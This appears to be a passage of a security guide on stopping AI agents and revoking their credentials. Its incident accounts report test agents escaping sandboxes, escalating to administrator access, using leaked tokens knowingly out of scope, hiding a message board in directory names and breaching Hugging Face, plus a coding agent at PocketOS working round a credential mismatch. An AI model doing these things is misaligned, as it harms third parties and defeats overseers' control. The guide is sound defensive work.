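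Most owners today would probably get "Indeterminate", because common cancellation methods, including those of MCP, don't require a service to prove that it has stopped. During an incident, owners can still use that result to decide which services to block by other means, such as suspending an account, and which records to check for late actions.

### Who may press the switch

*The Law of Stop (2026)*, a legal article, asks who may stop what, under what conditions, and against whose objection. A company needs to answer these questions before an incident, because the engineer who first notices a misbehaving agent may not have the right to disable it, and the manager whose project depends on the agent may object. GitHub allows an enterprise owner to give selected members permission to manage credentials, so a company can authorise on-call staff without making them full owners. Okta's procedure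 requires an administrator, so it may be delayed if none is available.

One sensible arrangement is to let many people suspend an agent but only a few delete its credentials or restart it. A mistaken suspension wastes some time, while a mistaken deletion can take months to repair. Wider access also gives an intruder or an angry employee more chances to misuse the switch, which is another reason to keep the widely available version reversible.

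People are too slow for some incidents, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Only an automatic control could have prevented that, and it would have had to act before the command ran. Whether software should make the decision depends on how often it would be wrong and what its mistakes would cost. If *p* is the probability that the agent is misbehaving, *C* the cost of stopping it wrongly and *L* the loss that a correct stop prevents, then stopping is worthwhile when:

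*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

Suppose a correct stop would prevent a loss of $20,000. If a mistaken short pause costs $200, pausing is worthwhile once the probability that a stop is needed exceeds about 1%. If mistakenly revoking every credential in the company costs $20,000 in lost work, that probability has to exceed 50%. Automatic triggers therefore suit narrow, reversible measures, such as holding one agent's next deletion at the gateway, and people should usually decide on the broad ones. The trigger also needs evidence that the agent cannot alter. *The Law of Stop* warns that an agent can now corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it, so a gateway's records are safer than the agent's own account.

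Official guidance has not settled these questions, and NIST had not finished its consultation in November 2026. *The Law of Stop* judges the emerging body of AI law "deeply deficient" measured against its questions about stopping. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing law already implies a duty. Published incidents have made harm from agents foreseeable, so they argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. This is an argument, not a court ruling, and it does not specify how quickly revocation must work.

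GitHub advises companies to write a response plan in advance and to learn how to revoke each type of credential that can reach their code. A written plan can still fail if it omits a credential or relies on someone who has left, so companies need to rehearse it. A company could give a test agent the same kinds of access as a real one, have it start a sub-agent, queue a job and schedule a task for an hour later, and then ask the person on call to stop it. The company could then measure how long that person takes to act, when each service accepted its last request, and whether the queued job or the scheduled task still runs. The exercise should also include restoring the agent, since staff who have never done so may hesitate to stop a real one.

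## Agents that obtain new credentials after revocation

Even a well-rehearsed shutdown covers only the credentials the owner knows about. An agent may find others people have left exposed, or use one credential to create another. Both happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face days after OpenAI had revoked the agents' own credentials.

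The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were meant to have no open internet access, and installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for them. Most of the details come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an examination of about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for METR and another safety group, Redwood Research. That investigation stops at 13 July, so OpenAI's account is the only source for later events.

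### The shared credential

Many of the agents shared, by design, one Artifactory credential meant for installing packages. On 26 June an agent used it to obtain a refresh token, then exploited a flaw in the renewal process to get an administrator's token. Agents created one administrator account 13 minutes later and a second nine minutes after that, and neither account depended on the shared credential.

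A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the flawed renewal route and stopped giving the shared credential to new agents. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

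The revocation worked, and OpenAI describes no later use of the old credentials. But early on 8 July, agents found another way to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 9 July, Artifactory issued them anonymous access tokens that lasted a year, although they failed to use these to gain administrator access. They also set up a message board by writing messages in the names of directories, which they could create without logging in. Revoking credentials does not keep agents out of a service that accepts anonymous requests or gives a new token to anyone who asks.

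Revocation also didn't change the agents' reason for looking for credentials. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this unsolved group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents hoped data on Hugging Face would reveal how the scoring worked.

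### Credentials that other people had exposed

On 9 July an agent found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the message board whether anyone had a login. About 26 hours later, another agent found working user tokens in a public Hugging Face dataset. OpenAI counts 14, all with write access, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two. The agent posted the tokens to the board, where agents in later tests could use them too.

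In an archive of public text posts, agents also found a login for an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They were using the account 45 minutes later, and it became a store for stolen credentials and attack tools. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count in late July, the agents broke into a total of four accounts on four public services.

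OpenAI could not revoke these credentials, because it had neither issued them nor known about them. Hugging Face could have cancelled its own tokens if it had found them first, but scanners of public code often miss datasets. OpenAI had some warning that its agents would use such tokens. On 13 May an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file, and on 26 May agents found six more and used them to create a repository and a web relay.

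The agents sometimes knew that these tokens were not their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that described "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". The agent called this "arguably unauthorized" but weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

On 11 July the agents used the tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to make one of its servers reveal the server's own credentials. The credentials were on the message board within 26 minutes. Over the next two days, the agents collected keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. One stored object held 136 keys, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*.

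Wijk and colleagues describe how some of the agents reacted after Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. One found that its token for a code host had expired and considered making a new one, but it could not reach the system it needed and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a Hugging Face token was now conclusively invalid. These few cases are weak evidence of how agents respond to revocation, because a large share of the agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

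### The signing key that agents left behind

Also on 13 July, agents broke into the rebuilt Artifactory through a new flaw. They stole its signing key and used it to create an administrator token. Half an hour later, they had listed Artifactory's users, groups and permissions.

Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there in encrypted form, together with the means to decrypt it and code for creating tokens. The new agents created an administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Agents then gained control of a cluster (a group of servers managed together) and read 956 secrets from a cloud store that day.

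Replacing the signing key at any point between 13 and 19 July would have prevented this by making the stored copy useless, but OpenAI did not yet know that agents had stolen it. Stopping the agents that stole the key would not have prevented it, because other agents used the key. Short token lifetimes would not have helped either, because agents could still have used the key to create a new token after every token from 13 July had expired.

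### The clean-up and the call to Hugging Face

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led to the discovery. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, an agent created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours after it was created.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts models had created, shut down six groups of programs they had started, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. Deleting the accounts alone would not have been enough, because anyone with the signing key could have created more.

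Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from the Organization 1 account. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke them, they learned that it had already rotated two of them after the break-in it had announced on 16 July. Hugging Face had also seen OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not connected its tests with the break-in until this contact. Three days before it, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Investigators can use a record of which credentials a company revoked, and why, to recognise that two investigations concern the same intruder.

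According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face revoked and rotated the credentials it knew to be affected, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to rotate their tokens. It did not wait for anyone to report the credentials. OpenAI called a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents, so waiting for that call would have left the two credentials working for another week.

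The precaution was sensible because the agents had disguised the secrets they stole. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the agents' method of scrambling data. Revoking only the secrets from the first search would have left three quarters valid.

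### Credentials that create other credentials

Before revoking a credential, an owner needs to know which other credentials its holder can create with it, and whether those stop working when the original is revoked.

| Credential | What the holder can create or obtain | What can survive its revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | A token for any user, with any expiry time | Accounts and keys created with those tokens |
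| Refresh token | New access tokens | Access tokens that the issuer cannot revoke |
| Enrolment key | Membership of a private network for another machine | Machines that have already joined |
| Administrator account | Other accounts, keys and permissions | Everything the account created |
| Login for a secrets store | Copies of the secrets inside | Every copied secret |

A stolen signing key is particularly dangerous because the thief can forge tokens without going through the issuer. Forged tokens don't appear in the issuer's list of issued tokens, so an owner who cancels every token on that list misses them. The thief also chooses the expiry time, so the issuer's limits on its own tokens don't apply. At Hugging Face, agents used a stolen signing key to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte file from a user's private storage. To block forged tokens, the owner has to make every verifier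 reject the stolen key.

Refresh tokens do less damage, since they normally produce tokens only for one user or program. But this limit can fail. On 26 June, a flaw in the renewal process allowed an ordinary refresh token to be used to gain administrator access. The accounts created with that access would have kept working after the refresh token was revoked, so the owner has to look for accounts as well as access tokens.

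An enrolment key admits new machines to a network. In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents found a key for the company's private network and used it to enrol an outside machine, which an unrelated customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. From that machine they reached 181 devices, according to noze. Revoking such a key stops new machines from joining but does not necessarily remove those already enrolled, so the owner also has to check the membership list.

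Programs can also use the identity of the server they run on to create credentials. According to trackr.live, agents used accounts belonging to Hugging Face's storage software to request tokens valid for 24 hours. The agents also installed self-restarting programs on eleven servers, so deleting the running copies would not have stopped those programs. An intruder still present on such a server can request another token as soon as the owner cancels the last one.

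As long as one of these creating credentials works, the list of things to revoke can keep growing. Suppose that deleting an account takes two minutes. Removing 22 accounts takes 44 minutes, and at the pace of 26 June, when agents created two accounts nine minutes apart, an agent could add:

*44 ÷ 9 ≈ 5 new accounts*

If the owner first cancels everything that can create accounts, the list of what to delete stops growing, and the order of the remaining deletions matters much less.

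### An order for the coding agent

The coding agent in the first section holds a model key, a one-hour cloud token and a GitHub token, which can start jobs that obtain new cloud tokens. Suppose the agent has gone wrong, GitHub takes a minute to stop accepting a revoked token, and the owner needs five minutes between measures.

If the owner blocks all existing cloud sessions at 12:00 and revokes the GitHub token at 12:05, the agent can still start a job just before 12:06 that obtains a cloud token valid until 13:06. If the owner instead revokes the GitHub token at 12:00, cancels the agent's jobs once the token has stopped working, and blocks all existing cloud sessions at 12:05, access ends at about 12:05. With the same measures, the first order takes 66 minutes to end access and the second takes about five.

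A full response could follow this order:

1. Stop the agent and both sub-agents, so that they cannot react to the steps that follow. If a thief has the credentials, secure the agent's machine instead.
2. Revoke the GitHub token from the account of the user who owns it. When GitHub refuses the token, cancel every job started with it.
3. Delete any SSH keys created with the token, and undo its changes to the automated jobs. A changed job could obtain a cloud token the next time it runs.
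4. Block existing cloud sessions. If the provider cannot revoke its tokens, remove the permissions behind them.
5. Search the cloud account for new users, keys, enrolled machines and scheduled tasks, and delete them.
6. Revoke the model key.
7. Look for copies of credentials in logs, shared storage and the sub-agents' files, and replace every secret that the agent could read.
8. Test that the old credentials fail, then issue new ones and restart the agent.

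The model key comes late in the revocation order because it cannot create other credentials. At the rate of spending in the METR theft, leaving it active for ten more minutes would cost about $200. With enough staff, one person can revoke it while another deals with GitHub. As with any kill switch, work that the agent has already queued elsewhere has to be handled separately.

The order of revocation depends on each token's permissions. If the cloud token had administrator rights, the agent could use it to create permanent users within seconds, so the owner should block it as early as the GitHub token. Revocation is harder when the agent can use each account to regain access to the other. This would happen if the cloud account also stored an administrator's key for GitHub, because GitHub jobs can already obtain cloud access. The owner would then have to block the agent's access to both at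 the same moment, or first break the connection, for example by making the cloud refuse all requests from GitHub jobs.

Owners can work out this order before an incident by listing, for each credential, what it can create and which other credentials it can read. The list may also reveal permissions that the agent does not need. Without permission to start deployment jobs, the coding agent could not use its GitHub token to gain access to the cloud.

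### What the incident implies for ordinary agents

The agents at OpenAI worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. A company with one coding agent and a solvable task should expect much less determined behaviour.

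OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. This setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but a large effect is plausible because the customer version includes instructions to stay within bounds. A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough for a large group. It would reduce the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven, and in that attack a single agent posted the Hugging Face tokens that others used.

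The other 5% or so of the agents ran on the released model GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards. One of these agents checked that exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another took a production credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. A third obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to read further secrets, but the server's narrow permissions blocked it, which limited the damage without anyone having to notice the theft.

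*Every credential was a read*, published by the identity security vendor Delinea, notes Anthropic's disclosure that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The methods were as basic as exploiting weak passwords. A model that guesses a password has obtained a credential that nobody gave it, just like one that finds a token in a dataset.

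Attackers also direct agents to do this. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. The attacker exploited a flaw in a public notebook server, and an agent then took two cloud credentials from the server and used them to retrieve an SSH key from Amazon's secrets store. In under an hour, the intruder was copying a database. The case is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, because a person wanted the theft. However, revoking only the two cloud credentials would have left the SSH key working.

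The clearest case from ordinary use remains PocketOS, where a coding agent on a routine job used a token it had found itself. One case cannot show how often deployed agents do this, but the agent needed only a usable token within reach, without an impossible task or disabled safeguards. After revoking an agent's credentials, an owner should remove any others it could find on the machine before restarting it there with the same blocked task.

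## How revocation can be abused or cause damage

A system that can revoke an agent's credentials within seconds can also do so by mistake, or at the request of somebody who wants the agent to fail. A false revocation cancels a credential that nobody has stolen and that its owner still needs. The less proof the issuer requires before revoking a credential, the more easily an outsider can cause a false revocation.

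### What a reporter has to prove

GitHub's public revocation interface requires the full token, so a hostile sender gains little power they did not already have. GitHub also suggests the interface to owners who want to revoke tokens from an old account they can no longer access.

Requiring someone to present a token to revoke it protects the owner less well when the credential is hard to misuse. If a key works only from the owner's network addresses, or a token works only with a separate private key, a thief who copies it cannot use it but might still get it revoked. Single-use refresh tokens have a similar weakness. Someone who finds a used one in an old log cannot renew anything with it, but if they submit it, an issuer that treats reuse as a sign of theft may revoke the agent's whole series of tokens.

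In GitHub's partner programme, the issuer of a token acts on a message that GitHub has signed. An outsider cannot forge the message but can make GitHub send one by publishing the token. When somebody posts a bot token in a chat on Discord, a bot called Polycord deliberately copies it to a public page on GitHub and immediately deletes the page. GitHub recognises the token and reports it to Discord, which cancels it and tells the user. A notice titled *Your (bot) token leaked* explains to owners that a monitoring program uploaded their token to protect them. Volunteers also use this method to cancel tokens that scammers have stolen.

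Publishing a token to get it cancelled is safe only if the issuer acts faster than thieves. In the 2023 test of a leaked AWS key, a stranger tried the key 80 seconds after publication. If the issuer only emails the owner, the person who meant to help has made a working token public. Reporting the token through a private channel, such as GitHub's interface, avoids that risk.

An unsupported claim that a credential is compromised is the weakest proof for revoking it. In 2018 Trustico, a company that resold website certificates, asked the certificate authority DigiCert to revoke its customers' certificates. Secplicity thought the motive was probably commercial, because Trustico wanted to move its customers to a competing authority. DigiCert revoked only the certificates whose private keys it had received. It put the rest of the request on hold until it had proof that the keys were compromised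 or knew more about the cause.

The Trustico dispute also showed that accepting possession as proof lets a company that holds other people's credentials force their revocation by disclosing them, whatever its motive. Drift, the chat agent whose tokens thieves took in 2025, held credentials for hundreds of businesses and could have done the same to its customers.

If software decides when to stop an agent, an attacker may be able to get the agent suspended without reporting anything. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to attempt a forbidden deletion, and a gateway would then suspend it. The suspension would be correct, but the attacker could trigger another one whenever the agent returned to the page.

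### A forged key in 2017

An issuer also has to check properly any proof that a private key has leaked. In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, Böck (2017) tested whether two large certificate authorities did so. Industry rules required them to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its private key had leaked. Böck registered two domains under a hidden identity, obtained a certificate for one from Symantec and for the other from Comodo, and forged a private key for each.

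The certificates used RSA, a method in which the public key includes a large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. A private key file contains *p* and *q* and usually a copy of *N*. Böck's forged files combined the real *N* from each certificate with secret numbers from an unrelated key. Tiny numbers show how this can deceive someone. Suppose the certificate's *N* is 3,233, which is 61 × 53, and a forged file gives the same *N* but lists 47 and 71 as the primes. A person who compares only the two copies of *N* finds a match. Multiplying the primes exposes the forgery:

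*47 × 71 = 3,337, not 3,233*

Böck posted the forged keys on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and reported them together with genuine leaked keys to make the reports look less suspicious. Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key, but Symantec revoked the certificate. Böck owned the domain, so the mistake did no harm, but the same method would probably have worked against other people's websites.

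Symantec then explained the revocation badly. Its first email to the domain's owner mentioned an order it could not process, and its second mentioned a "cancellation request". Even after Böck pointed out that the key was faulty, Symantec's support staff told the owner that the private key was compromised. A real customer would have had no way to discover or contest the false report.

When Böck searched for how to check that a private key matches a certificate, almost all the results recommended the faulty method of comparing only the public parts. One of those results was a page by Comodo, although Comodo's own staff had not relied on that method. A reliable alternative is to sign a random message with the private key and verify the signature with the certificate's public key. If the issuer chooses the message, a reporter can prove possession of the key this way without sending it.

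The issuer of an ordinary API key can avoid Symantec's error by looking up the whole key in its records. The risk remains for agents that identify themselves with certificates or signed requests, because the issuer may never have held the private key.

### Malware that deletes files after revocation

In May 2026 attackers made revocation dangerous. On 11 May they took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The malware, which its makers call Mini Shai-Hulud, collected credentials from the machines that installed it, including any in saved Claude Code conversations. It then used stolen publishing rights to infect other packages, including those of the model developer Mistral AI within hours.

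The malware also installed a monitor that used the stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the monitor deleted the user's home directory, which holds documents, settings and, often, unpublished code. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* adds that the monitor ran for 24 hours. An owner who revoked the token immediately, as most incident plans advise, could lose those files within about a minute.

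Infinum found that if a developer belonged to no GitHub organisation, the malware created a public repository and posted the developer's token there with a warning that revoking it would wipe the developer's computer. A well-meaning stranger who found the token and reported it to GitHub could have triggered the wipe before the developer could object.

Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, links the warning to an npm token, while Snyk and Infinum describe a monitor that checks the GitHub token. Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which detected the attack. Responders who don't know which version they face have reason to isolate the machine before revoking either token.

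Copies of the monitor soon appeared elsewhere. Somebody published the worm's code on 12 May, although Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* says it may differ from the version used against TanStack. In June, JFrog (2026) found the monitor in 96 malicious versions of packages from Red Hat's cloud services. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes an August attack in which the monitor ran whatever command the attackers had most recently supplied, so nobody could tell in advance whether revoking the token would delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing.

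Opening an infected project in a code editor or in Claude Code could also start the August attack, even if no one installed a package. A security engineer or an AI agent sent to investigate could therefore infect another machine.

### The safer order and its cost

Marinho recommends the following order:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on so that the evidence in its memory survives.
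2. Copy the monitor's files and other evidence without running them.
3. Remove the monitor and everything that could restart the malware, including the entries it added to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor.
4. Revoke the credentials, starting with the npm token so that the malware cannot spread further.
5. Check what the thief did with them.

Disconnecting the machine is safe because the monitor acts only when GitHub refuses the token, and it can't receive a refusal offline. The machine must stay offline until someone has removed the monitor, because if it reconnects after the token is revoked, the monitor will receive the refusal and act. Waiting for the monitor's 24 hours to run out is unreliable, since the malware restarts with each Claude Code session and might install a new monitor.

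Before any of these steps, Infinum told its whole engineering team not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs, and then scanned every company computer centrally. It found no infected machines, so it never faced the trap it had prepared for. The message was still sensible, because one engineer following the usual advice could have triggered a deletion. Early public advice was less careful. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* relayed the security company Socket's recommendation to rotate all secrets immediately.

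The delay gives a thief with a copy of the token more time to use it. Suppose that warning the staff, isolating the machine and removing the monitor takes 90 minutes. For a model key, at the hourly loss in the METR theft, that would cost:

*1.5 × $1,190 = $1,785*

Many owners would accept a delay in revoking a credential to save a developer's files. With a publishing token, however, the delay also harms strangers. In the August attack, malware used stolen tokens to spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours.

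An owner may be able to shorten the delay by revoking the token as soon as every infected machine is offline and removing the monitor later, because an offline machine cannot detect the revocation. This works only if the owner has found every infected machine, and Marinho still advises cleaning them before revoking the token.

An owner could also remove the token's single sign-on authorisation at GitHub, which reduces what the token can do without cancelling it. The monitor requests only the profile of the token's user, so its request would probably still succeed. This is inferred from Snyk's description of the monitor, so an owner should test it on a machine that holds nothing valuable before relying on it.

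Automatic revocation can trigger malware that monitors a token and deletes files when the token stops working. Disabling the malware before revoking the token is safer, but a scanner that finds a GitHub token in public code cannot detect the malware, and the issuer has no access to the machine. Developers therefore have good reason to keep backups that their machines cannot delete. Such traps are rare compared with ordinary leaks, so they are a weak reason to abandon automatic revocation.

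### DigiCert's mass revocation

A revocation can also cause an outage when it is justified and no attacker is involved. In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had sometimes omitted an underscore from a value used to check that customers controlled their domain names. The certificates worked normally and the fault did not involve stolen keys, but DigiCert (2024) announced that it would revoke them because they had not passed a proper check. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to do so.

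At 22:36 UTC on 29 July, DigiCert told affected customers that they had a day to replace their certificates. Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), the company's incident report, says many customers did not see the notice in time, although DigiCert used email, telephone, its status page and its management website. Some mistook the email for phishing. Most affected customers replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems could not finish within a day.

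One customer, the health industry company Alegeus Technologies, asked a US court for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a court can issue before hearing both sides. According to CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, Alegeus argued that it had only 21 hours to replace its certificates, that revoking them would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, and that waiting seven days would do little harm. The presentation counters that industry rules require customers to accept immediate revocation, and that the court had not received all the contract documents.

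The court granted the order on 30 July. The order protected only Alegeus's certificates, but DigiCert decided 51 minutes later to delay the revocation for every customer by up to 120 hours. DigiCert (2024) explained that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates without interrupting essential services. It had been discussing this with browser makers before the court ruled, so the order was probably not the main reason for the general delay. DigiCert finished revoking all 83,267 website certificates on 3 August, after five days instead of one.

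DigiCert first planned to delay revocation only for customers with exceptional circumstances. But it had rejected every earlier request for more time, so it kept no record of who had a good reason. When it began asking, so many customers claimed an exception that its staff could not review them all. Even at one minute per certificate, reviewing all 83,267 would have taken nearly 1,400 hours. On 1 August it gave up on the reviews and extended the deadline for everyone who had not yet finished.

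DigiCert had reason to fear revoking the certificates late. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, another certificate authority, partly because of late revocations. In the public discussion of Rowley's report, one critic argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have guaranteed the outages. Chrome's representatives accepted that customers faced difficulties but worried that delays were becoming routine.

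As a remedy, DigiCert planned to support ARI, which lets a certificate authority tell a customer's software to renew a certificate early. Another critic objected that this would not help customers who had no such software. The idea suits agents better, because an agent that already renews its tokens automatically could respond to an early renewal notice within minutes. Early renewal would not help after a theft, however, if the thief could also renew the token.

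An issuer of agents' credentials could face a similar lawsuit, because stopping a customer's agents may interrupt payments or medical services. Clear contract terms would help the issuer defend an urgent revocation in court, but a hospital whose agent had just stopped would still need a replacement credential or staff who can take over the agent's work.

### When to revoke without a review

An issuer that receives a report can revoke the credential at once or investigate first. The earlier rule for stopping a misbehaving agent applies here too, with the loss from waiting calculated from the length of the review. The issuer should revoke without review when:

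*p × h × t > (1 − p) × c*

Here *p* is the probability that the report is true, *h* the hourly loss if it is, *t* the hours a review would take, and *c* the loss from the outage if the report is false. The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from a false revocation.

If the hourly loss is $1,190, as at METR, and the review takes two hours, waiting on a true report costs $2,380. The table gives the outage cost at which revoking on a false report is as expensive as waiting on a true one. If a false revocation would cost less than this, the issuer should revoke at once.

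| Probability that the report is true | Break-even outage cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | $264 |
| 50% | $2,380 |
| 90% | $21,420 |
| 99% | about $235,600 |

The result depends heavily on the quality of the proof. A reporter who supplies a working key from a public web page has almost certainly shown that it leaked, so immediate revocation is justified even if a mistaken outage would be expensive. An unsupported claim that is as likely to be false as true justifies immediate revocation only if the agent is cheap to interrupt. If checking takes ten minutes instead of two hours, the break-even cost at 99% falls from about $235,600 to about $19,600, because waiting costs much less.

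The rule assumes that losses grow steadily, which is wrong when a thief copies data, as in the five-minute theft that Microsoft described. Suppose the data is worth $500,000 to its owner and a thief has a 10% chance of taking it during the review. The expected loss from waiting when the report is true is then $50,000, about 21 times the figure for model use. But if the thief has already taken everything, revoking this credential two hours sooner may save nothing.

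It also ignores harm that immediate revocation does when the report is true. DigiCert was certain that its certificates were faulty, so *p* was 1 and the rule would have favoured immediate revocation however large the outage. If *d* is the damage that preparation would avoid, the comparison becomes:

*p × h × t > (1 − p) × c + p × d*

When the report is certainly true, this reduces to *h × t > d*, meaning that the loss from waiting exceeds the damage that waiting would prevent. For DigiCert, the hourly loss from waiting was probably small and the damage from revoking before customers were prepared was probably large, which supports a delay. In the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, the damage *d* includes the deleted files. At METR's rate, saving $5,000 of a developer's work would justify waiting up to about four hours.

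An attacker can also lower *p*, the probability that a report is true, by sending false reports. Suppose an issuer revokes automatically because 99 of every 100 reports have been true. If an attacker adds 900 false reports to the next 100, only 99 of the 1,000 are true, and the break-even cost falls from about $235,600 to about $260. An issuer that keeps using the old estimate will shut down hundreds of legitimate agents. It can estimate *p* separately for each kind of proof, so that a flood of unsupported claims doesn't affect the estimate for reports that contain a working key.

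A credential's issuer and owner may face different losses from theft and revocation. METR's credits were free, so the model's developer bore the loss when they were stolen, but an outage would mainly have harmed METR. If each had applied the same rule to its own losses, they could have reached opposite decisions about whether to revoke.

### Suspension before permanent revocation

A reversible suspension needs less evidence than a deletion because a mistake costs less, as with a short pause by a kill switch. With $2,380 at stake in the review, a deletion that would cost $20,000 if mistaken is worthwhile only if the report is at least 89% likely to be true. A suspension that would cost $500 if mistaken is worthwhile if that likelihood is at least about 17%.

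When a report is doubtful, the issuer can suspend the credential, ask the owner, and then restore or delete it. GitHub's public interface does not offer suspension, but it requires the full token, which makes permanent revocation easier to justify there than it would be for an issuer that accepts weaker evidence.

Suspending a credential can also cause damage. If an agent misses a midnight payment run because its credential is suspended, restoring the credential at one o'clock does not undo the loss. A suspended token fails in the same way as a revoked one, so suspension would also have triggered the Mini Shai-Hulud monitor. An attacker who can get an agent suspended repeatedly may do as much damage as one who gets its credential deleted.

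Someone also has to find the fault while a service is shut down. One of the public services that METR shut down in May 2026 had a bug that could expose unpublished data. METR reports that staff restored the service a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found it. The attackers did not return to that service, so the mistake did no known harm.

### Limits, approval and notice

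Rate limits restrict how many agents a false reporter can disable at once. They also slow honest reports after a large theft, and an attacker might use up the limit with false reports to delay a genuine one. An attacker can get around a per-sender limit by using many network addresses. Limiting suspensions per owner prevents this, but it could leave a stolen credential working once the owner's limit is reached. Issuers can avoid much of this problem by strictly limiting unsupported claims and setting a much higher limit for reports that include a working credential.

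Requiring a second person to approve a revocation guards against a mistaken or angry administrator. This suits actions that affect a whole company, such as deleting every employee's tokens. GitHub's *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) recommends reserving that action for major security incidents. Two-person approval is less suitable for a single stolen key, because if the second person takes 30 minutes to answer, the delay costs about $600 at METR's rate, and far more if the thief is copying data. A company could therefore require two people only for deleting credentials in bulk. A second approval adds little if both people look at the same false report, so the second person should check the evidence independently.

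Telling the owner before revoking a credential gives them time to prepare a replacement. GitGuardian advises checking which programs depend on a credential before revoking it. But a thief or a misbehaving agent with access to the owner's email could also read the advance notice. If the issuer suspects theft, it should usually suspend the credential first and explain immediately afterwards.

The explanation should identify the credential, give the reason and explain how to object. Symantec did none of these. GitHub does better by emailing the owner that somebody disclosed the token through the revocation interface (GitHub, 2026). It also adds an entry to the owner's security log, so an owner who doubts the email can sign in and check the log without following a link. This is useful because some of DigiCert's customers mistook a genuine email for phishing.

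An agent also needs an explanation when its access is revoked. If a service refuses its token with a general error, the agent may treat the refusal as a fault to work around, as the agent at PocketOS did when it hit a credential mismatch. This mistake would be less likely if the service replied that the owner had deliberately withdrawn access, and if the agent had instructions to stop when that happens. These measures would not restrain an agent that ignores instructions.

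### Protecting the power to revoke

Whoever controls revocation can shut down every agent in a company. For example, an attacker who steals a GitHub enterprise owner's account could use the company-wide controls to stop automated systems and lock out most of the people who would repair them.

The credential that operates a kill switch therefore needs better protection than those it cancels. It should not be on a machine where an agent runs or in a store that an agent can read, and a hardware security key makes it harder to steal. Where the issuer allows it, the credential should permit only suspension. A thief could then use it to cause an outage, but not to steal data or create accounts for permanent access.

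At least two people should be able to revoke credentials from separate accounts, so that one still can if a thief takes over the other's account. They also need a way to restore service that does not depend on the credentials they have just cancelled. A script that signs in with an administrator's token and deletes the company's tokens one by one may delete its own before it finishes, and then it cannot stop the agents that are still running.

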